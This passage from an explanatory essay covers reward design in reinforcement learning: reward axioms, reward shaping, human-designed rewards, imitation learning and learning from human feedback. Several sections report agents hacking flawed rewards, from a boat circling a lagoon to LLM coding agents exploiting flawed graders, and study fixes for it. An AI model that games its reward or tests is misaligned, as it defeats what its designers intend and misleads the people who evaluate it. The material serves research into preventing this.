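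In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles in which chance decides which history occurs. A Markov reward that matches these preferences, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

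1. *Completeness*: of any two options, one is at least as good as the other.
2. *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. *Independence*: if A is better than B, it is still better after both are mixed with the same chance of C.
4. *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
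5. *Temporal γ-indifference*: adding the same step before two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four axioms are the standard ones of expected utility theory, and the driving test example used one of them, continuity, to find a break-even success rate. The van's goal violates the fifth because refuelling at A reverses the preference between refuelling and not refuelling at B, which multiplying by a factor between 0 and 1 can't do.

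Some ordinary safety rules violate the independence axiom. Suppose a taxi company wants the fastest service with no more than one crash per 10,000 bookings. Its slow service has 0.5 crashes per 10,000 bookings and its fast service has 1.5, so it chooses the slow one. Then suppose snow will force it to cancel half of all bookings, whichever service it runs. The rates fall to 0.25 and 0.75, both within the limit, so the company switches to the fast service. The snow is equally likely either way, so under the independence axiom it shouldn't affect the choice. A crash penalty subtracts a fixed amount of reward for each crash, but the company wants to limit the crash rate, and in general no fixed penalty produces the same preferences as a limit.

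Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that completeness excludes goals involving values that can't be compared, as some philosophers believe happiness and justice can't, and that independence excludes some attitudes to risk. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines tasks with several objectives, risk-sensitive tasks, and *modal* tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. For example, the requirement that a robot always be able to return to its starting point is modal, because it applies even if the robot never goes back.

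*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats the five axioms as having settled the reward hypothesis on its own terms. This result supports the case for human input less than it might seem to, because a reward model trained on people's judgements also produces a single number and faces the same limits if it scores one step at a time. A reward that depends on the whole history removes the need for the fifth axiom but not for the other four. Human judgement can help designers find a reward for a goal only if such a reward exists.

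### How a small mistake grows

A reward may look reasonable until an agent gets very good at maximising it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The aim is to finish the race quickly, and the researchers assumed the score would reflect this aim. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course.

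The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

The researchers' assumption would have been reasonable for boats being steered toward the finish. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually quoted in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's words: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

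Reinforcement learning researchers usually call this problem *reward hacking*. Knox and colleagues object that the term implies that the agent is at fault, when it has correctly optimised a flawed reward. The term is also hard to define precisely. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) offered the first formal definition, which calls a proxy reward *unhackable* if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. This condition is so strict that hardly any useful proxy meets it.

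Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead start from a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leads to a worse result than the base policy:

J(π_proxy, R) < J(π_base, R)

Here R is the true reward, J is the expected return, π_proxy is the policy obtained by optimising the proxy, and π_base is the base policy. This definition reflects why the problem is hard to foresee. The designer checks the reward against familiar behaviour, where it works, but training then takes the agent into situations where nobody has checked it.

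### Do more capable agents make it worse?

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, argued that getting the reward right can become more important as learning algorithms improve. A strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, so the weaker one may end up closer to what the designer wanted. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead.

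Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this idea in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to a pandemic, giving insulin and playing an Atari game. They trained agents with neural networks of different sizes, and in some cases varied the length of training, the precision of the actions or the quality of the observations. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true reward. The true reward fell with five of the nine flawed rewards, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

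In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The true aim was to keep journeys short, but the proxy reward was average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the slip road. Suppose the other 20 cars travel at 100 km/h if the car stays there, and all 21 travel at 90 km/h if it merges. Stopping the car gives a higher average speed, about 95 km/h, even though that car never completes its journey.

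Most of the proxies were positively correlated with the true reward, even after training. But Pan and colleagues had chosen the flaws, so five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often real designers go wrong. The insulin result also depends on whose wishes define the true reward. The larger networks gave more insulin and lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because their true reward was the cost to a patient with little money, but a patient with good insurance might consider it a success.

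Karwowski, Bai and colleagues later measured how common the pattern is (*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). They generated many small artificial tasks, each with a true reward and a series of proxies that moved gradually away from it. In 19.3% of experiments, the true return rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. That figure depends on how they generated the proxies, but it shows that a flawed reward often does no damage of this kind.

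Karwowski and colleagues also explain the effect geometrically. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, and all the possible policies together form a solid with flat faces. Each reward corresponds to a direction, and training moves the policy as far as possible in the proxy's direction. As long as the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, this almost always improves the true return at first. When the policy reaches an edge of the solid, it has to turn, and its new path may lead away from the true goal. They propose stopping training before this can happen, which requires the designer to know roughly how wrong the proxy might be and may mean giving up some improvement.

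Laidlaw and colleagues tested a different remedy on Pan's traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks, penalising the agent for moving too far from a base policy. The usual penalty compares how likely the two policies are to choose each action, but a small change in action can lead to quite new situations, so theirs compares how often the policies reach each situation and what they do there. It prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty, both in those tasks and in training a language model. However, it needs a sensible base policy, which in the traffic task came from a model of how people drive.

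The agents in Pan's experiments learned their task only from the reward. Language models start out knowing a lot about what people usually want, and the evidence on them is mixed. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), models trained to write code against a flawed grader behaved much like Pan's agents. A model with 1.5 billion parameters exploited the flaw at a rate of 8%, compared with 45–50% for models with 7 to 8 billion. Using larger models also did not solve the problem in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which tested models of up to 14 billion parameters on text versions of simple grid tasks.

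*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend among coding agents. Nearly all did well on the tests they could see, but the stronger agents' scores dropped less on hidden tests, although none did equally well on both. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend over time. A more capable model is better at both finding loopholes and working out what the designer meant, so capability alone doesn't predict whether it will exploit a loophole. Whether training has rewarded the model for doing so probably matters a good deal.

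Researchers are also trying to work with rewards they know to be imperfect. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an agent against a set of plausible rewards, so that it can't rely on the flaws of any one of them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the hand-written reward and uses human feedback to correct it. OpenAI suggested that a little human feedback might have been enough to stop the boat from going in circles.

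## What goes wrong when designers add hints to the reward?

A designer who knows something about a task can add that knowledge to a sparse reward as hints. A robot that has to reach a charging point, for example, might also earn a little for every step towards it. Researchers call this *reward shaping*, after the way animal trainers reward closer and closer approximations to the behaviour they want. It is the oldest way of putting human knowledge into a sparse reward. The agent trains on

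R′ = R + F

where R is the base reward and F is the hint. The designer means F as guidance, but the agent receives only the total, so a careless hint becomes part of the goal.

### Paying for progress

Suppose the robot starts 5 steps from the charger and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. Reaching the charger gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Each step closer gives 1, and stepping back has no penalty. Going straight to the charger earns 5 + 10 = 15, while stepping forward and back for all 200 steps earns 100. A robot that can keep track of time can earn 112 by stepping forward and back for 194 steps and then walking to the charger.

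Discounting doesn't reliably prevent this. When the robot is one step from the charger, finishing at once is worth 11. Stepping back, stepping forward again and then finishing is worth γ + 11γ², which is 10.88 if γ is 0.95 and 11.32 if γ is 0.97. With the same hint, a robot that maximizes its discounted reward will finish the task if γ is 0.95 but step back and forth forever if γ is 0.97.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into this problem when they trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the part of each circle where it approached the goal and lost none on the rest.

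A time penalty may not stop the circling. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example in which every step has a penalty of 1, reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and a hint adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward then gives a net reward of 2 and a step back gives -1, so each round trip still adds 1 to the total reward.

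The designer could instead give a reward of -1 for every step that doesn't lead towards the goal and 0 for every other step. The agent then no longer gains reward by looping. But Knox points out in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that this reward goes wrong if somebody moves the goal, or if the designer was mistaken about which steps lead to it. A reward of -1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal avoids both problems, because the return is then the negative of the time taken.

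### Hints that cancel out

There is a kind of hint that can't create such loops. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start by giving each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which can express how promising the state looks. The hint for moving from s to the next state s′ is the discounted change in potential:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that adding such a hint leaves the set of best policies unchanged. To see why, add up the discounted hints over an episode of T steps:

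[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γᵀΦ(s_T) − γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the two ends survive. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. If the final state has a potential of zero, or if the episode goes on forever with γ below 1 and the potentials stay bounded, the first of the two remaining terms vanishes as well. This leaves

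return with hints = return without hints − Φ(s₀)

No action can change the agent's starting state, so the hints shift every policy's return by the same amount and the ranking of the policies stays the same.

In the charger example, the potential could be minus the number of steps left, so that it is −5 at the start and 0 at the charger. Without discounting, a step closer adds 1 to the reward and a step back now subtracts 1. Going straight to the charger still earns 15, while two hundred steps back and forth earn nothing.

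A robot that is one step short of the charger when time runs out has still gained 4 points from hints, because the episode ended at a potential of −1 instead of 0. A drone that crashed beside its landing pad could keep points for progress in the same way. The designer can prevent this by setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode, however it ends. Knox says that people often overlook the theorem's assumptions, including that a task without discounting must be certain to end.

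Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that any other kind of change, apart from rescaling the whole reward, can make a worse policy come out best unless the designer knows more about the task. Without discounting, this is because hints that don't come from a potential can add different amounts to two routes between the same states. In some task those routes will be almost equally good, and the hints will tip the choice towards the worse one.

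Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains the result another way, by showing that potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing a learner's initial value estimates. A learner that gets no hints, but starts with estimates based on the potential, makes the same updates throughout training as one that gets the hints. Enough experience can therefore correct a poorly chosen potential.

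### What the designer still has to know

Safe hints are not necessarily useful. The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. It lets the agent find the best action by looking one step ahead, but a designer who knew those values would already have solved the task. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) studies teachers who already know the best policy and its values and use them to design rewards for a learner.

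Designers more often have to settle for a rough estimate of each state's value. Ng and colleagues tested their method on a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and each move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Reaching a goal 8 squares away should take about 10 moves, so they estimated the value of that starting square as −10. Such an estimate needs only a map and a little arithmetic. In a maze, though, hints based on the same estimate can reward the agent for walking into a dead end near the goal and penalize it for walking out. The hints don't change the best policy, but the agent may take longer to find it than it would without them.

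Even a sensible potential may help only a little on a complicated machine. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares potential-based hints with ordinary ones on a humanoid robot and finds only a marginal gain in learning speed. However, the potential-based hints were much less sensitive to how large the designer made them.

The theorem also takes the base reward as given, so safe shaping can make a sparse reward easier to learn from but can't fix an incorrect one. If OpenAI's researchers had added potential-based hints to the score in CoastRunners, the best policy would still have been to circle the lagoon, and good hints would have helped the boat find that policy sooner.

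### Hints in driving rewards

Few designers of driving rewards seem to have used the theorem. Knox and colleagues found hints in 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed, and arguably in 2 more. These hints encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, pass other vehicles, avoid changing lanes or steer straight at all times. Each of these is sometimes bad driving. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

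A reward for saving fuel can also conflict with other aims, but unlike these hints, it rewards something people care about in itself. If the designer has weighted it correctly, a slightly longer journey that saves fuel is a good trade. Giving up anything of value to improve lane position is a bad trade, because nobody cares about lane position for its own sake.

Knox and colleagues closely examined eight of the shaped rewards. None of the eight papers separated the hints from the true reward or discussed whether the hints changed the best policy, and only two acknowledged using shaping. One of those two reported that its cars failed to take the best line partly because they always tried to stay in the centre of the track, which the reward encouraged.

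Such damage is easy to miss. Hints can speed up learning while lowering the best result the agent can reach, so a designer who watches only the learning curve sees an improvement. Knox recommends first writing a correct reward without hints, then adding any hints as a separate function and plotting both returns during training. If the return with hints rises while the true return falls, the designer can see what has gone wrong.

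### How experts write rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied how people who know reinforcement learning write reward functions. They first surveyed 24 practitioners from company laboratories and universities. Twenty-two had used trial and error to refine their most recent reward function. Seven had seen an agent exploit a loophole, and 13 had changed the reward because the agent had stopped improving.

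Designers who tune a reward by trial and error can fit it too closely to the algorithm they are using. Booth and colleagues call this *overfitting* and tested for it with a small task called Hungry Thirsty. An agent lives for 200 steps on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry on any step unless it has just eaten, and it can't eat while thirsty. On each step when it isn't thirsty, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

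The designer sets four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A simple correct answer is 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained agents on 5,196 settings of the reward's four numbers and ranked the settings by how well the agents ate. When they changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the settings again, the order was almost unrelated to the first, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means the same order. Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. In the most extreme case they found, the same reward kept agents fed for about 46 steps per episode under one algorithm, but under another the agents ate about once every 47 episodes. When the researchers repeated this case with more agents, the gap narrowed to roughly 28 steps versus 3.

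They then gave the task to 30 people who had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The designers of the ten best agents would win a bonus. Participants had to write a reward that worked wherever the food and water were. To check each final reward, the researchers calculated the best policy under it and compared how well that policy performed with the best possible performance.

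Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when food and water were in opposite corners. Overall, 53% of the participants had written a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least one layout.

Almost all the participants (97%) had added hints, although every algorithm on offer could learn the task from the plain reward. They tried about four rewards each on average. Among the 22 who tried more than one and whose final choice passed in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had overfitted their reward. The test for overfitting was rather strict, because it counted a reward as overfitted if any earlier attempt by the same person did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms, even if the final choice suited the algorithm that person was using. The finding that 53% of the rewards were wrong doesn't depend on this test and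 is more worrying.

Booth and colleagues recorded what participants said as they worked and traced the wrong rewards mainly to a habit of judging how good each situation was by itself and giving it a number to match. Of the 30 participants, 83% did this. But the algorithm adds the numbers up over the whole episode, so it also matters how long the agent can stay in a situation and how much reward it loses by leaving. Only 30% mentioned anything like this.

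One participant reasoned that it is best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and better to be free of thirst than free of hunger. The resulting rewards were:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

These rewards seem reasonable as a list of how pleasant each state is, but if the food is 9 steps from the water, the best policy is to drink forever and never eat. Suppose the agent is lucky enough to reach the food without becoming thirsty. It earns 9 × 0.3 on the way, about 10 for ten steps of eating, and −9 for walking back thirsty, which comes to 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. If it stays at the water and keeps drinking, it earns 0.3 on every step without thirst, and averages 0.17 per step even if it is thirsty one step in ten.

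Another participant noticed the problem but didn't avoid it. They said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the agent would stay at the water to collect it instead of looking for food. Yet their final reward function gave 0.5 for this state, and it failed when the food and water were far apart.

The study covers one toy task. Its "experts" had only an hour, and most were students, 17 of them working towards a PhD. But they had just four numbers to set and an exact measure of success, which designers of a driving reward do not have. Booth and colleagues suggest that practitioners define one reward to state the problem and a second, adjustable one to help the algorithm learn.

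### Treating a written reward as evidence

Because designers can make such mistakes, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose in *Inverse Reward Design* that an agent should treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than take it literally. The agent would interpret the reward in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

In their example, an engineer, Alice, writes a reward for a robot that must reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. She tests it on maps with grass and dirt. Later the robot reaches lava, which Alice never thought about. Her reward contains no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive in.

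Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is likely to write a reward that produces good behaviour on the training maps:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour it produces in training)

The number β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Using Bayes' rule, the robot infers which true rewards could have led Alice to write the reward she did. Her maps had no lava, so a true reward with a huge penalty for lava fits the evidence as well as one with no penalty. The robot is therefore fairly sure of the true reward for grass but treats the reward for lava as unknown.

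It then chooses the route with the highest worst-case total reward. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, the direct route takes 5 steps and crosses one unfamiliar square, and a detour takes 9 steps. The robot considers −10, 0 and +10 as possible rewards for the square. The direct route could score as low as −15, while the detour always scores −9, so the robot takes the detour.

In simulated tests, this robot avoided lava much better than one that followed the written reward. It could do so even without a lava detector, using only raw sensor readings, in which lava looked different from grass or dirt. The task became much harder when a classifier first sorted every square into a familiar type, because the classifier labelled some of the lava as the target.

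Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method has a drawback, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid valuable things, such as a pot of gold. They suggest that the robot use its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer a question, which would bring a person back into the training.

Booth's results partly support this approach. Eleven participants wrote rewards that worked in the easy layout but failed in the hard one. A robot that treated those rewards as evidence only about the easy layout would have had reason to be careful elsewhere. But five wrote rewards that failed even in the easy layout. The method's simple model treats a designer's errors as random noise, whereas the participants tended to make the same error, so an agent would need a model of that tendency to correct for it.

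### Checking a reward against comparisons

Another approach leaves the designer in charge but provides a better way to check the work. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduce the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, which measures how far a reward agrees with a person about which behaviour is better. The person compares pairs of attempts, and a program calculates which attempt in each pair has the higher return. If there are no ties,

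coefficient = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

The result ranges from −1 to 1. Potential-based hints don't affect it if the attempts in each pair start from the same state, because the hints then change both returns by the same amount.

One of their examples uses a driving reward that gives 10 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that completes 90% of its trips and crashes on the rest has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car, while most people would choose the parked car. The reward and human preferences agree on the other five of the six possible pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The coefficient shows that something is wrong but not how much it matters, because it counts every disagreement equally, even one about whether a car that crashes on one in ten trips should be on the road.

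Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty, and showed them all 12 attempts ranked from best to worst. With only the rewards and this ranking, the practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% with a chart added. They rated their mental workload at 3.19 on a seven-point scale without the coefficient and about 1.9 with it. However, the ranking came from the task's exact measure of success, not from a person, so the experiment shows how useful the coefficient is when the comparisons behind it are perfect.

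A second study used real human comparisons and a harder task. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners tune the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of video clips and picked the better attempt in each, and the participants saw 15 of those pairs. After every change to the weights, all participants could see the returns for each pair, and six also saw the coefficient.

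Agents trained on those six participants' rewards landed on the pad in 63% of tests, compared with 20% for the other five. The difference was barely statistically significant. The average of 20%, with a standard error of 20 percentage points, means that one participant's reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. One more successful participant in that group would have changed the result considerably. The coefficient also saved participants little work. They adjusted the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without.

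The researchers then had a program, instead of a designer, choose the eight weights that best matched the 148 comparisons. Agents trained on these rewards landed on the pad in 70% of tests with a new training method based on the coefficient and in 50% with the standard method, a difference that could be due to chance. The new method did about as well as the practitioners who had seen the coefficient, and significantly better than those who had not. The hand-written reward that comes with Lunar Lander succeeded every time, so a hand-written reward can still beat a learned one if someone finds a good one.

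People trained in reinforcement learning, with four numbers to set and an exact measure of success, wrote a wrong reward about half the time. Human input therefore helps only if some other use of human judgement, such as demonstrating a task or comparing two attempts, is easier than writing a reward. The Lunar Lander results offer some support for comparisons, though a single researcher made them. Rating behaviour as it happens may be no easier than writing a reward. Booth and colleagues point out that Knox and Stone had already found the same short-sightedness in non-experts who hand out rewards to a learning agent. They judge the latest step and largely ignore how the rewards add up.

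## How is human judgement turned into a learning signal?

When a trainer presses a button marked "good", the algorithm can treat the press as a reward to add to the others, as a judgement of the last action, or as evidence of what the trainer wants in general. The same press leads to different behaviour in each case. Methods of learning from people therefore differ in what the person does and in how the algorithm interprets it.

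### Copying a demonstration

In *imitation learning*, a person performs the task while a computer records each state and the action the person took. A network then learns to predict the action from the state, much as an image classifier learns to predict a label. Training uses no reward, so sparse or delayed rewards can't slow it down and nobody has to write a reward function. The person's demonstrations specify the goal, because the network is trained only to match the person's actions.

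Engineers also train policies to copy human choices when they already have a sparse reward. A policy that starts out copying most of these choices correctly soon reaches its first successes, and ordinary reinforcement learning can improve it from there.

Copying demonstrations gets harder as tasks get longer. A robot's mistakes change where it is, whereas an image classifier's mistakes don't affect which picture comes next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell pointed out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) that after one mistake a learner may face observations completely unlike those in the demonstrations, so it is likely to make more mistakes.

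Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step while the learner is still on familiar ground, and suppose it never finds its way back after the first one. In a task of T steps, a mistake at the start spoils T steps, a mistake at the second step spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

ε[T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of T. With ε at 0.001, a 100-step task contains 4.9 wrong steps on average and a 200-step task contains 18.8. A learner that recovered from every mistake at once would average 0.1 and 0.2. *Curriculum-Based Neighborhood Sampling For Sequence Prediction* (2018) cites the general result, by Ross and Bagnell, as an extra cost of T²ε.

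Machines that move through a continuous range of positions can do much worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that in some seemingly harmless tasks, the learner's error when it acts on its own exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, T. For example, a steering error of 1 millimetre that grows by 10% at every step reaches nearly 14 metres after 100 steps.

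According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), when the learner picks from a fixed list of actions, changing the loss function may be enough to remove the harmful effect of task length. With continuous actions, no change to the learning procedure can rule out error that grows exponentially with task length. The paper instead studies policies that output several actions at a time, and demonstrations that deliberately explore beyond the expert's usual path.

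### Correcting the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed collecting the expert's advice in the situations that the learner gets itself into. Their algorithm, *DAgger* (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
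4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain the policy and go back to step 2.

After several rounds, the engineers keep the policy that does best in validation tests. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) says DAgger's main advantage is that it teaches the learner to recover from its past mistakes. If a typical mistake then takes three steps to undo, the 200-step task with ε at 0.001 averages about 0.6 wrong steps instead of 18.8. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that DAgger's theory holds for any *no-regret* learner, roughly one whose average error approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight.

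The expert must still name the right action for a machine they aren't controlling, and it is hard to judge how far to turn a steering wheel when turning it has no effect. DAgger also treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) observes that this is a poor measure on a road beside a cliff, where steering slightly towards the edge matters far more than steering slightly away from it. To distinguish these errors, the learner needs to know how bad the consequences of each will be, which reintroduces something like a reward.

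*Human-gated* correction is more natural for the expert. As with the memory-card robot, the operator takes over when something starts to go wrong and hands back control once the danger has passed. The algorithm then trains on the operator's actions during the takeover. This concentrates the new data where the policy is failing, but it also makes what the policy learns depend on the operator's timing. An operator who always steps in late demonstrates how to recover from trouble but not how to avoid it.

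A classifier decided whether the memory-card robot had succeeded, so the operator's takeovers served only as guidance. When a learner only copies the takeovers, they define the goal, and the learner cannot discover that the operator's method was clumsy.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function that would explain a demonstrator's behaviour, then trains a policy on it. This captures what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, which a policy that only copies their actions does not learn. The method helps when a reward is hard to specify, because the demonstrator specifies it through their behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave driving as their example. They could drive competently but did not believe they could write down a reward for driving well.

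Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* set out the basic difficulty in 2000, which is that many different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. Suppose a person steers a robot five steps to the right, to a charger. The demonstration fits a reward of 1 for reaching the charger, a reward of 1 for every step to the right, or a penalty for every step before the charger. It also fits a reward of zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is equally good. Adding potential-based hints to any of these rewards produces endless further candidates, because the hints leave the best policy unchanged.

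These rewards agree as long as the charger stays where it is. If someone moves it to the left, a robot that has learned to value steps to the right will walk away from it. More demonstrations in the same room don't show which reward is right, but one with the charger in a different place would. Ng and Russell suggested preferring rewards that make the observed policy better than the alternatives by the widest possible margin. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, but it is still a rule of thumb.

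Abbeel and Ng found that for some purposes it isn't necessary to identify the right reward. They described each state by a list of *features*, φ(s), such as which lane the car is in and whether it is touching another car, and assumed that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of them, w · φ(s). The expected return of a policy is then

w · μ(π), where μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The vector μ(π) gives how much of each feature the policy accumulates. If the learner's totals match the expert's, the two get the same return under any set of weights, including the unknown true one.

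Their algorithm alternates between finding the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin and using ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights. It stops when no weights give the expert more than a small lead. The engineers can then pick one of the policies by inspection, or mix them.

In a simulated motorway, one of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles. In the "nice" style, which put avoiding collisions first, the driver spent 13.3% of the time in the left lane and the learned policy 9.0%, the largest gap among the six reported features. The method reproduces the demonstrator's aims, whatever they are. When the driver hit as many cars as possible in the "nasty" style, the algorithm inferred a positive reward for collisions, and the learned policy spent 13.3% of the time in collision, against 11.7%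 for the driver.

The designer still has to choose the features. If passengers care about sudden braking and no feature measures it, the learner can match every feature total and still give a rough ride. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loss is limited by how much of the true reward the features leave out, so the guarantee is weak if they leave out a lot.

Real demonstrators are also inconsistent, and then many different mixtures of behaviour match their feature totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose among them by taking the most evenly spread distribution over whole paths that still matches the totals. Where actions have predictable results, this gives each path the probability

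P(path) = exp(reward of path) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all the paths. Two routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and a route that scores 2 points more is e², or about 7.4, times as likely. An occasional detour no longer contradicts the reward, as it would if the algorithm assumed a perfect driver.

It matters that the formula covers whole paths. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the station, one by the left turn and two by the right turn. The path formula gives each a probability of one third. A model that assigns probabilities turn by turn, based only on the best route beyond each turn, gives the left-hand route 50% and the others 25% each, so the layout of the streets would look like a preference for the left-hand route.

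Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on the routes of 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, who covered over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The researchers described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route and 77.7% for the best rival method. The gain over the best rival is statistically significant but small. A reward learned this way reflects the drivers' trade-offs, which may differ from those of a passenger who pays by the mile.

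### Rating what the agent has just done

People who can't demonstrate a task can still rate an agent's attempts at it, as long as they can tell whether it is going well. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), in which a person watches the agent and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad.

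Knox and Stone argued that a trainer's key presses already account for an action's later consequences, because an attentive trainer considers where a move leads before rating it. In their view, the agent therefore shouldn't treat the key presses as rewards and maximise their sum. Instead, TAMER learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how the trainer would rate action a in state s, and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Because the trainer has done the credit assignment, the agent only has to look one step ahead, and learning Ĥ is a supervised learning problem.

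Suppose the trainer gives the robot +1 for each step towards the charger and −0.5 for each step away. An agent that maximises the sum of its ratings gains 0.5 from each pair of steps forward and back, so it can collect 50 over 200 steps by shuttling, but only 5 by walking straight to the charger. A TAMER agent compares +1 with −0.5 at each step and walks to the charger. Short-sighted human ratings do no harm here because the algorithm is designed for them.

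A rating still arrives a moment after the action being rated. TAMER therefore spreads the credit over recent steps according to how long people take to react, with an assumed minimum of 0.2 seconds. In one task, the agent acted about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone treated all delays from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If the trainer presses a key just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. If the trainer presses nothing, TAMER leaves the model unchanged, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

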